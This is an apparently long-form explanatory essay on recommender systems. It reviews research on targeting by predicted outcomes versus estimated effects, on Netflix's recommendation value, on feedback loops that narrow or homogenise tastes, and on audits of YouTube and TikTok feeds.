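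*Causal Classification* (2022), by the same two researchers, treats the choice between predicting outcomes and estimating treatment effects as a trade-off between bias and variance. A predicted outcome is a biased measure of a treatment effect, but it varies less from one sample to the next than a direct estimate of the effect does. If the people with the highest predicted outcomes also tend to respond most to the treatment, ranking people by predicted outcome can be more accurate than ranking them by estimated effect.

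Fernández-Loría and Provost compared two ways of finding the people an ad would influence. They used data on almost 14 million users from Criteo, an advertising company, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of them. They trained one decision tree to estimate the ad's effect on purchases and other conversions. They trained another only on users who had not seen the ad, to predict conversions without it. The second tree had less than a sixth as much data and no information about how anyone reacts to the ad, but it was better at finding the people on whom the ad worked, because the characteristics that predicted buying also predicted responding to the ad.

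Even with a lot of data, estimating effects isn't necessarily the best way to choose a recommendation. In *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and three colleagues compared ways of building Spotify playlists that people would listen to for longer. Models trained directly to pick the best option made better choices than models trained to estimate effects, even with more than half a billion observations. This is a reason not to pursue precise effect estimates for their own sake. It is weaker support for ignoring effects altogether, because the models still learned from what happened under different choices.

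The Criteo result and the student aid result are compatible. Advertisers start with the people most likely to buy, while universities and retention departments tend to start with the people most likely to fail. These are opposite ways of targeting by predicted outcome, and the Criteo data support only the first. Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that outcome prediction has performed poorly in customer retention, and they recommend experiments to evaluate any targeting rule, including non-causal ones. Their own comparison depended on Criteo choosing at random who saw the ad.

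*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) compares targeting by risk with targeting by estimated effects in five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk of a bad outcome seemed to benefit somewhat more, the reverse of what happened with the student reminders, although the estimates were too noisy to be sure. Targeting by estimated effects clearly beat targeting by risk only in the class-size trial. In three of the others, the two performed similarly.

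The researchers then simulated much better estimates by letting the model use people's actual outcomes, which no real system could know in advance. Targeting by effects won in all five trials, and it usually kept its lead even after they distorted the data to imitate confounding. I would treat that as an upper limit, and probably a generous one, because it treats luck in people's outcomes as predictable. Still, the two sets of results suggest that the trouble with targeting by effects lies mostly in estimating them. As Liu and colleagues point out, a policymaker may also prefer to help the worst-off first even when others would gain more, and no estimate of effects can show that preference to be wrong.

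### What a Netflix recommendation adds

Streaming services face the same problem every time they fill a home page. Fernández-Loría and Provost repeat a McKinsey estimate that 75% of what people watch on Netflix comes from recommendations. That figure counts all viewing that started with a recommendation, so it doesn't show how much of it would have happened anyway.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the two, using the viewing records of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. In their model, each person picks one title a day, or none, from a catalogue of about 7,000:

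value of a title to a viewer = viewer vector · title vector + recommendation bonus + chance

The dot product represents the title's own appeal. It works as in matrix factorisation, except that the model calculates the viewer's vector from what they have watched so far. The bonus applies only when the title appears among the viewer's recommendations, and its size depends on the title and how prominent its position is.

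Netflix recommends titles to the people it expects to like them, so the more a title appeals to someone, the more likely it is to be recommended to them. The researchers controlled for the information available to the recommender and relied on the remaining differences in recommendations, which they attribute to random exploration. If the recommender used information the researchers missed, the estimated bonus from being recommended would include some of the title's own appeal.

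The researchers checked the model with a five-week randomised experiment that had about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from others. They fitted the model to the control group and used it to predict where viewing would go when some titles became less visible. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

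They then simulated replacing Netflix's current recommender with simpler ones. Here engagement means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

These differences are large for a company of Netflix's size, but much smaller than someone might expect from the 75%. Even with random recommendations, most viewing would continue, since people can search or resume a series. The 4% is also only a rough measure of a decade's progress, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation rather than the system Netflix once ran.

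Another calculation comes closer to the question of what a recommendation changes. People who get a recommendation for a title are far more likely to watch it than an average viewer who doesn't. Zielnicki and colleagues split this gap into three parts:

- **Selection (51.3%):** the people Netflix picks were already more likely to watch the title.
- **Exposure (6.8%):** a recommendation makes any viewer more likely to watch it.
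- **Targeting (41.9%):** the people Netflix picks respond more strongly than the average viewer does.

Suppose, using round numbers that roughly fit these shares, that an average viewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title on a given day, and a recommendation raises it to 3 in 1,000. For the people Netflix picks, a recommendation raises the chance from 16 to 30 in 1,000. Comparing 30 with 1 would suggest that the recommendation brought in 29 extra viewers per 1,000, but it brought in only 14, and the other 15 reflect Netflix's selection of people who were already more likely to watch.

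The targeting share depends partly on the model's assumption that every viewer gets the same bonus for the same title in the same position. When chances are this small, the formula then predicts a larger response from people who already like a title, much as the hybrid rule for student aid gives larger effects to students with a 50% chance than to those with a 10% chance. The researchers acknowledge that the model leaves out individual differences in responsiveness. Their experiment tested how viewing moves between titles, not whether the people Netflix picks are especially responsive.

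If the assumption is roughly right, though, it helps explain why ranking by predicted behaviour works as well as it does. Hardly any title has even close to a 50% chance of being someone's choice on a given day, so a higher prediction usually goes with a larger effect. The exception would be a title the person is almost certain to watch anyway, such as the next episode of a series they are halfway through.

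Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. The experimental check and the frank account of the model's limits make the estimates more credible than a typical company claim, but Netflix has an interest in showing that its recommender is valuable, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on its data.

They are also estimates of engagement. Zielnicki and colleagues note that engagement tends to go with satisfaction and with keeping a subscription, but they decline to make precise claims about whether viewers are better off. Their model treats everything else a person might have done that day as a single option, not watching. An extra day of viewing therefore counts the same whether it replaced an hour of boredom or an hour of sleep. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves, whether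 more engagement is good for the user depends on what it replaces.

### Compared with the next-best item

People usually can't react to a post in a feed unless the system shows it to them. If X's software correctly predicts a 6% chance that someone will like a post, showing it adds 0.06 expected likes for that post. But another post would otherwise have filled the slot. If that post has a 5% chance of a like, choosing the first one adds only 0.01 expected likes to the feed.

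To estimate what a recommendation changes, Netflix engineers measure incrementality, which is what the service would lose if it removed an item and the recommender filled the gap with its next-best choice. For example, if a show draws 1,000 plays in a week but 900 of those viewers would have watched something else on Netflix, its incremental value is 100 plays. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that raw clicks reflect both a title's quality and the behaviour of the model that placed it. A good title can look weak because a new model puts it in a poor position.

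The method relies on exploration and on knowing how likely each pick was. To estimate what would happen without a certain show, it combines occasions when the show was the system's first choice but exploration put the second choice on the screen with occasions when the first choice was something else and the system showed it. It weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the choice would appear, so a choice that had a 10% chance counts ten times. This corrects for the system showing some items much more often than others.

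Guo and colleagues tested this version only in simulations. For whole rows of titles on the home page, they multiplied how much a row adds when it is available to the recommender by how often it is available. A row of niche documentaries might be hard to replace for the few people who see it, while a row of hits might be easy to replace but available to nearly everyone. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in lost engagement across 11 experiments in which Netflix had removed rows. This is good evidence that a platform can measure the effect of its choices from exploration data, at least on average over many viewers, but the experiments didn't test whether the estimates hold for any individual viewer.

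## What happens when a system learns from its own recommendations?

Netflix can estimate the effect of its recommendations because it chooses some of them partly at random. A system that always shows whatever it predicts will do best learns only from reactions to its own top picks. Through this feedback loop, the system can settle on a false estimate of someone whose tastes stay the same, or it can change the tastes it is estimating.

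### An unlucky start

Suppose that someone likes cookery and football equally, and clicks on half the videos they see about either topic. The system starts without any data and estimates the chance of a click on each topic from its log:

estimate = (clicks + 1)/(videos shown + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 make both estimates start at 50%. The system tries each topic once and then always shows the one with the higher estimate.

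| Video | Topic | Reaction | Cookery estimate | Football estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Cookery | Click | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | Football | No click | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | Cookery | No click | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | Cookery | Click | 60% | 33% |
| 102 | Cookery | No click | About 50% | 33% |

The person happened to click on the first cookery video and skip the first football video, and the system then stopped showing football. It would return to football if its estimate for cookery fell below 33%, but the chance of that ever happening after video 2 is about 15%. By video 102, the log contains about 50 clicks on cookery and none on football. Only one of the 102 videos was about football, so the log is weaker evidence of a preference for cookery than it appears.

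By this point the cookery estimate is accurate, but the football estimate stays wrong because the system has stopped collecting the data that could correct it. Showing the person twenty football videos would very probably reveal the mistake.

Suppose instead that each cookery video raises the person's chance of clicking on the next one by 0.2 percentage points. After 100 of them, the chance has grown from 50% to 70%. If the system then showed twenty videos on each topic, the person would click on about fourteen of the cookery videos and ten of the football ones. The system would be right that they prefer cookery, but only because of how they reacted to the first two videos.

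In the first version of the example, what the system shows changes (feed drift) while the person stays the same. In the second, the person's preferences also shift. The two logs would look much alike, but exploration solves only the first problem. In the second version, more data would just confirm the system's estimate.

### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out what follows if exposure changes people's interests. The researchers, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describe a person's interest in an item by a number *μ*, which is positive if the person likes the item and negative if they don't. In their simulations, the person clicks with probability σ(*μ*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*μ*</sup>), which is 50% when *μ* is 0 and 73% when *μ* is 1. A click raises the interest by a small step *δ*, and ignoring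 the item lowers it by the same amount. The average change each time the item appears is therefore

average change in interest = *δ* × (2σ(*μ*) − 1)

If *δ* is positive, this comes to +0.46*δ* when *μ* is 1, −0.46*δ* when *μ* is −1, and zero only when the person is indifferent. A mild interest in an item, or a mild dislike of it, therefore tends to grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if a system keeps showing such an item forever, interest will almost surely grow without limit in one direction or the other, so the person eventually clicks nearly always or nearly never. The proof assumes that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size and that, once interest is far enough from zero, it moves further away by at least a fixed amount on average. Under weaker assumptions, interest still moves arbitrarily far from where it started, but it may return.

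All this depends on exposure strengthening interest. In a simple version of the model, each showing multiplies the person's interest by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.01, interest is 2.7 times as large after 100 showings. If people tire of what they see and *k* is −0.01, interest falls to 37% of its starting value over the same number of showings, and no recommender can push it to an extreme.

When interest reinforces itself, the recommender affects how quickly it becomes extreme. The researchers simulated one person, 100 items and several recommenders that each showed five items at a time. A recommender that knew the person's exact interests and showed the five highest drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them by exploring. One that picked items at random was slowest. Greater accuracy made the problem worse because an accurate recommender keeps showing the items the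 person is most likely to click on.

Adding a little random exploration to the perfectly informed recommender drove interests to extremes sooner, because the random picks turned up items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. Even purely random recommendations eventually produced extreme interests if the catalogue stayed the same.

A growing catalogue worked better, because a person can't build up much interest in an item they see only a few times. With enough new items, random selection and both exploring methods stopped the drift over 10,000 rounds, but the perfectly informed recommender still caused it. However, the model treats all items as unrelated, so each new football video would count as a new interest even if the person was becoming obsessed with football.

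### People who follow the prediction

In matrix factorisation, by contrast, a reaction to one item changes the predictions for similar items. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied the loop in a system of this kind. They assume that people like an item somewhat more often than the system predicts if its score is positive, and somewhat less often if its score is negative:

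actual chance − predicted chance = *γ* × *α* × 2.33*s*e<sup>−*s*²</sup>

Here *s* is the item's score, the product of the user vector and the item vector. The sensitivity *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the person's preferences change, and *α* keeps the result between 0 and 100%. The last part of the formula is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for strong ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions don't change them much. For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like. If *γ* is 0.2, the actual chance is 69%.

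The system therefore receives more likes than it predicted and raises the score, but the actual chance of a like then rises above the new prediction too. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary enough, this process has only one balance point, where the user vector is all zeros and the system predicts indifference to everything. From any other starting point, the vector grows longer with every update. In their simulations, which included real film and song ratings, the predictions moved towards certainty that the user would like or dislike an item.

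The result follows rather directly from the premise that the simulated person always goes a little further than the prediction, in whichever direction it points. Even a mistaken first guess about them would therefore come true. The proof is a useful warning about what would happen if people behaved this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated content that made up as little as 0.1% of the catalogue. If a user initially leaned towards this content, the system found it through similar but ordinary items and showed the user more and more of it. The researchers had in mind content that a platform would rather not promote, although a recommender should do the same for someone who likes obscure jazz.

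They then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They looked for users who, over a week, had seen an average of more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left them unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material than the second, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

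This is good evidence that the recommender had been showing these people too much borderline content, even when judged only by engagement. It doesn't establish that anyone's tastes had changed, although Kalimeris and colleagues see it as support for their account of echo chambers. If the users had come to want more of these videos, removing them should probably have reduced engagement. The increase can be explained at least as well by the system having misjudged people whose tastes stayed the same, perhaps because they watched such videos without wanting to like or share them.

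### How different people get the same recommendations

The loop can also make a system treat different people as if they were alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two film viewers who both like drama, though one also likes horror and the other science fiction. By chance, the system first recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. The system infers that they have the same taste and keeps recommending dramas. They keep rating these highly, so the system never collects the ratings of horror and science fiction that would show how their tastes differ.

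Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this problem with 100 users. Each user gets a fixed value from each item and can judge most of that value in advance. At every step, the user picks one item they haven't had before, based on how good it looks and its place in the list. An item in tenth place gets about 16% of the weight it would get in first place. Because users' tastes never change in this model, any harm comes from poor estimates.

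Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. If each has watched ten films and four are the same, the result is 4/16 = 0.25. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often watch the same things, so they compared each recommender with an ideal one that used the true value of every item to every user.

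Systems that trained only once made similar users slightly too alike at first, but this excess similarity then faded. In systems that retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in the value users got. Users who got less value than the ideal recommender would have given them tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

That last pattern is a correlation, and both parts of it may have the same cause. A model that describes everyone with a few numbers will misjudge people with unusual tastes, which could lower the value they get and make their choices look more ordinary. This would still be unfair to them, and a platform that measures only average accuracy would miss it.

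### More variety for each person, less for the population

People's recommendations can become more similar to one another while each person sees more variety, as in this invented shop with three customers who each buy four things.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 tea, 1 soap | 2 tea, 2 paint |
| Ben | 3 paint, 1 rope | 2 tea, 2 paint |
| Cleo | 3 socks, 1 seeds | 2 tea, 2 paint |
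| Gini coefficient for each person | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient for the shop | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when purchases are spread equally and approaches 1 when one item out of many accounts for all of them. The individual version covers only the items a person has bought, and the collective version covers everyone's combined purchases across the catalogue. With recommendations, each customer divides their purchases more evenly, but the shop sells only two of its six products.

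*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on real Amazon purchases. The researchers used purchase histories donated by 2,191 Americans and grouped the purchases into 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins. They used the first six months of data to set up the recommenders and the simulated customers, then simulated two years of shopping. On each simulated day, the customers who had bought something that day in the real data bought the same number of items. At the end of each month, the recommenders retrained on the new purchases.

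The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a customer picked from the system's 20 recommendations. Otherwise the customer chose independently from a set that was 40% bestsellers, 40% their own past purchases and 20% random unfamiliar items.

As the adoption rate rose from zero to one, each person's purchases became more evenly spread, with the average individual Gini coefficient falling by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. For most recommenders, however, purchases across the population became more concentrated. LightGCN, which learns from the network of customers and products, more than doubled the average overlap between customers, while NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, reduced it by as much as a third. NeuMF also made the most accurate predictions, so a recommender can be accurate without making customers more alike.

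The results of a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar are consistent with the main result. According to *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), recommendations led people to explore new items, but different people's explorations were highly correlated.

These simulations use the individual Gini coefficient as their measure of variety. It measures how evenly someone spreads their purchases over the things they buy, so a person who bought nothing but tea would score 0, which means perfect evenness. A falling coefficient may therefore mean that people are discovering new products, or only that they are dividing their purchases more evenly among familiar ones.

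In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with a smaller Amazon sample and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. After two simulated years, higher adoption again generally went with more individual variety, weakly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. Collective concentration changed little on Last.fm but rose on Amazon, where the Gini coefficient for one recommender increased from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption.

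The researchers then followed each simulation month by month instead of comparing only the final results. Individual variety fell over time at every adoption rate, in both datasets. Customers who relied more on recommendations started with more variety, but it also declined. The researchers concluded that the increases in individual diversity reported earlier were "illusory".

That conclusion seems too strong. The adoption rates included zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole reason for the decline. The simulated customers often choose from their own past purchases, which could narrow their habits even without recommendations. The measure may contribute too, since repeat purchases of a few favourites accumulate as a purchase history gets longer.

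The effect of recommendations should be measured by comparing adoption rates, and individual variety is still generally greater when adoption is higher. But the later paper shows that a person's variety does not keep growing as the loop continues.

### Is the loop to blame?

These simulations model users differently. Jiang's and Kalimeris's users change with exposure, while Chaney's have fixed tastes. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, a customer who follows a recommendation picks from the list in proportion to the system's own scores, so the customer's taste plays no direct part in that choice. Real shoppers can reject a bad list, and they care about prices and brands, which the model leaves out. The concentration at full adoption is therefore probably an upper limit.

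Newer models add further assumptions about users. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) gives simulated users different degrees of confirmation bias, and treats such habits as at least as important to the feedback loop as the recommender. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) assumes that users' opinions shift towards what they are recommended. In this model, a small initial difference between two groups grows into polarisation, and adding diverse recommendations weakens the effect.

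Other assumptions can reverse the result. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by Aridor and two colleagues in which users are wary of risk and learn about similar items from the ones they consume. In this model, each user's choices narrow without a recommender. Recommendations prevent that narrowing, but they still make users more like one another.

The choice of measure matters just as much. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a tool for building such simulations, surveys 14 earlier studies and reports that each used different metrics. Chaney and colleagues' simulation compared each user with whoever the algorithm currently rated most similar. When Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt it, they changed one line out of hundreds, so that each user was compared with the person whose true tastes were most similar. With that change, matrix factorisation made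 users less alike than the ideal recommender did, reversing the original result. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the original one may partly build in its result, because an algorithm tends to rate people as similar when they have consumed the same things.

Even when a recommender makes people too alike, the feedback loop may not be the cause. While testing CAFL, a causal correction for feedback loops, Krauth and colleagues isolated the loop's effect by comparing two matrix factorisation systems that made personalised recommendations. One learned from reactions to its own recommendations. The other had no feedback loop because it learned from reactions to randomly chosen items.

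The feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but less alike in a re-creation of Chaney's simulation. The second result is compatible with the finding that recommenders in Chaney's simulation made users more alike than an ideal recommender did, because ordinary recommenders also differ from the ideal one in having limited data and describing each person with only a few numbers. Krauth and colleagues conclude that these two limits can affect homogenisation more than feedback does, in which case breaking the loop would leave much of the homogenisation in place.

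## Do feeds on real platforms drift or narrow?

Simulations can't settle whether real feeds drift or narrow, so we need evidence from live platforms. That evidence now includes two large field experiments, several bot audits and comparisons of what different users saw. The results vary, partly because "drift" can mean that a feed keeps up with a user's changing behaviour or that it moves ahead of it. A feed can drift in either sense without becoming narrower.

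### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get users to go to bed by showing them friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, in which 28 celebrities told them it was late. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign increased night-time use of the app.

The platform ran the campaign as an experiment from 29 April to 6 May, with a randomly chosen 10% of its registered users. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a fixed amount, *b*, to the score of every reminder clip:

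score = usual score + *b*

The platform didn't tell the researchers how large *b* was. The boost made a clip more likely to reach a user's feed but didn't guarantee that it would. It ended for each user as soon as one clip had appeared, so a treated user saw at most one boosted clip, on an app that shows a typical user about 400 videos a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated group saw a reminder clip, as did 2.3% of the comparison group, whose feeds occasionally included one without a boost. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the many treated users who never saw a clip. If the campaign affected only people who saw a clip because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

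For six weeks after the boost ended, treated users spent roughly 0.8% to 1.0% more time on the app than the others. After that, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, but their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. In their account, it had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and like the system in the earlier example that stopped showing football, it had too few reactions to detect this. The campaign forced it to explore, and after the campaign ended, it kept using what it had learned. On this reading, the experiment moved the feed closer to what people already liked.

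Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treated group than in the comparison group. The share for anime was 2.5% larger, while the shares for books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% smaller. These are relative changes, so games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain more. We would expect this pattern if the system had revised its estimates of people's tastes.

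### Could something else explain the late nights?

Luo and colleagues argue that neither novelty nor accidental persuasion explains changes that lasted for weeks and spread across 38 categories. If the clips were simply a novelty, people should have gone back to normal after watching them, and the rest of their feed should have stayed the same. If the celebrities had accidentally persuaded people that staying up was fun, the effect should have faded as people forgot the message. The late-night effect did fade, from 13.8% in the campaign week to 3.6% eight weeks later, so persuasion is harder to dismiss than novelty.

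The clips may also have worked as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the system showed from how often people watched it. An advertisement should make people more likely to watch celebrity-related videos in particular. Instead, people became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category, and the celebrity-related categories didn't clearly gain more. The clips could have strengthened people's attachment to the app as a whole, but treated users didn't watch more live streams, which the video recommender doesn't control.

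Spillovers between the groups probably made the measured effect too small. Treated users' reactions also train the model that serves everyone else, so the comparison group's feeds may have shifted in the same direction. As a further check, the researchers compared users in each group who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and found no difference.

The change in the feed seems too small to have kept people up at night. Celebrity entertainment itself rose from 2.03% of recommendations to only about 2.06% during the campaign. The researchers suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, which would explain why people watched more of what they were shown. But staying up later could also have changed the feed. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so if people stayed up later for any reason, and late-night viewing leans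 towards games and anime, the mix in their feeds would change.

The results gave little support to another prediction, that the share of celebrity content would grow most for people who had been getting a moderate amount of it. The system should have had most to learn about these people, because it already had a firm estimate for those who got a lot or hardly any. The share did grow most in the middle groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

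Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign itself increased late-night use and changed people's feeds for weeks. The recommender's learning plausibly caused the extra use, but this is an inference. It could be tested directly by adding a third group who saw the clips but whose reactions were excluded from training.

The researchers also leave open whether anyone was better off, since their evidence for a better match is only that people watched more.

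### Following YouTube instead of a person

A more worrying possibility is that feeds lead users to more extreme political videos than they would choose themselves. Someone may watch far-right videos on YouTube because they like them or because YouTube keeps suggesting them, and their viewing history looks the same in both cases. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes by giving sock-puppet accounts the viewing histories of real people.

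The histories came from a panel of American desktop users in 2021 and 2022. The researchers selected 125 of them, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who made up only about 1% of all the histories. For each one, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then went on to the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked from the sidebar at random, and the last picked from the homepage at random. The comparison is a subtraction:

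user's contribution = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the recommended path

The result was positive for all three ways of following YouTube, meaning that people chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have led them to. The paths hardly differed for centrists, but the gap widened as people's histories became more partisan. With ten more far-right videos among the first 60, the gap was wider by about a third of a standard deviation in the partisanship scores. The results were similar for people who mostly watched far-left channels.

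The bots also helped explain an older finding that people who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them later. Bots that followed the recommendations after such a burst saw videos that were less partisan than the ones the real person went on to watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst is a sign that the person's interests have changed, and that YouTube's recommendations don't respond too strongly to it.

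This is good evidence that, on average, YouTube's suggestions were more moderate than heavy partisan viewers' own choices, but weaker evidence that the recommender played no part in those choices. The bots took the top suggestion or a random one, whereas a committed partisan would probably pick the most partisan video on the list. The histories also came from people who had been using YouTube, perhaps for years, so its recommendations may have helped form the preferences that the subtraction attributes to the user.

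The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the researchers scored whole channels instead of individual videos. The findings apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content. Nobody outside YouTube can rerun the earlier version to check whether the old fears about it were justified.

A recommender that doesn't escalate can still favour one side. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports a lean to the left in an audit with 360 bots, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in what TikTok showed the study's bots. Such a lean may matter a great deal in an election, but it could exist without any feedback loop.

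### How quickly an old profile fades

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested what happens when a person's interests change but the system still has the old record. They had bots watch 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's history.

After about 30 videos from the new history, the sidebar's suggestions were on average no more partisan than a centrist's, and the far-right videos disappeared between the 30th and 40th video. How long the bot had previously watched far-right videos made little difference. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared after 90, and they took longer to fade for bots that had watched far-right videos for longer. Real people may find an old profile harder to leave behind because, unlike the bots, they occasionally go back to the videos they are trying to avoid.

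On TikTok, searches seem to affect the feed even less. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 or 40, using three accounts for each combination of country and age. In April 2026, they used each account to scroll through the feed, search for terms related to harmful content, such as "casino", "blood" and "restrictive diets", and then scroll again.

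Before the searches, between 9% and 44% of the videos in the feed were harmful, depending on the country and age. In the search results, between 35% and 56% were harmful. When the accounts returned to the feed, the harmful share fell back to within a few percentage points of its starting level in all twelve combinations.

The exceptions to the rise were the Italian accounts aged 13 and 16, whose feeds already contained about as much harmful content as the search results. Searching also removed most of the protection that younger accounts had in France and Sweden. In all three countries, 24% to 35% of the videos in search results for accounts aged 13 were of kinds that TikTok restricts to adults.

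The return to the starting level is fairly convincing evidence that a few searches don't redirect the feed. With about 100 videos at each step, a single combination would have to change by around 12 percentage points to stand out from chance, but a large lasting shift should have appeared in at least some of the twelve combinations. However, the accounts moved to the next video after a second or less, and a person who searched for restrictive diets and then watched the videos to the end would give TikTok a much stronger signal.

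Because the accounts skipped everything so quickly, the audit mostly shows what TikTok serves to someone whose interests it doesn't know. Saffari and Pierri had also measured this over the previous New Year, when the accounts scrolled without searching for anything:

| Age given by the account | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

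These percentages of harmful videos are less alarming than they look. The definition of harmful covers 13 categories from TikTok's guidelines, and the largest was sexually suggestive content, some of which TikTok allows for adults. A language model labelled the videos, and its agreement with native speakers was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the same model labelled the videos at every step. Still, the kinds of content that TikTok prohibits for everyone were no rarer in the 13-year-olds' feeds than in the adults', which is a failure of moderation even if the feeds didn't drift.

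TikTok's feed shifts when an account keeps rewarding one kind of video. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking, watching or skipping, bring the feed closer to a chosen topic and mood. TikTok showed the program's account twice as much negative mental-health content as it showed a comparison account. Because the program was trying to find such content, the result shows how far a feed can shift in response to a user's behaviour but doesn't show how often this happens.

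Data from real users suggest that feeds often follow users' existing interests. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the TikTok histories of 347 people and found that 30% to 50% of their first thousand videos matched interests they had already shown. Liking videos and following accounts had the most influence. This seems to contradict Masood and colleagues' finding that a like didn't make the next 100 videos more similar to the liked one.

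The two results may be compatible. Vombatkere and colleagues counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the person had recently liked. Someone whose feed is already full of cookery will like cookery videos and then see more of them, whether or not the likes affected the feed.

### More titles and fewer hits on Netflix

A feed can follow its user closely without narrowing, so narrowing has to be tested separately. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the experiment, while the other got every improvement Netflix's engineers released during it, such as new ranking models and different weights on users' actions. None of the changes targeted titles by their popularity.

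The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up every title's squared share. If two titles each get half of all plays, the index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and if four titles each get a quarter, it is 0.25. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to others in the more popular half of the catalogue, and the less popular half gained almost nothing.

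Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much data each title produces. When a recommender can't predict whether someone would like a lesser-known film, a hit is the safer choice. A better model needs fewer plays to predict who would enjoy a moderately popular title, but the most obscure titles have too few plays even for the better model.

People in the improved group watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more different titles. The number of titles they watched for at least 45 minutes, or to the end if that came sooner, rose by 1.3%, so they didn't simply abandon the additional ones. The average title suited people about as well as before, with slight declines on a couple of measures that the researchers suspect came from extra titles people wouldn't otherwise have tried.

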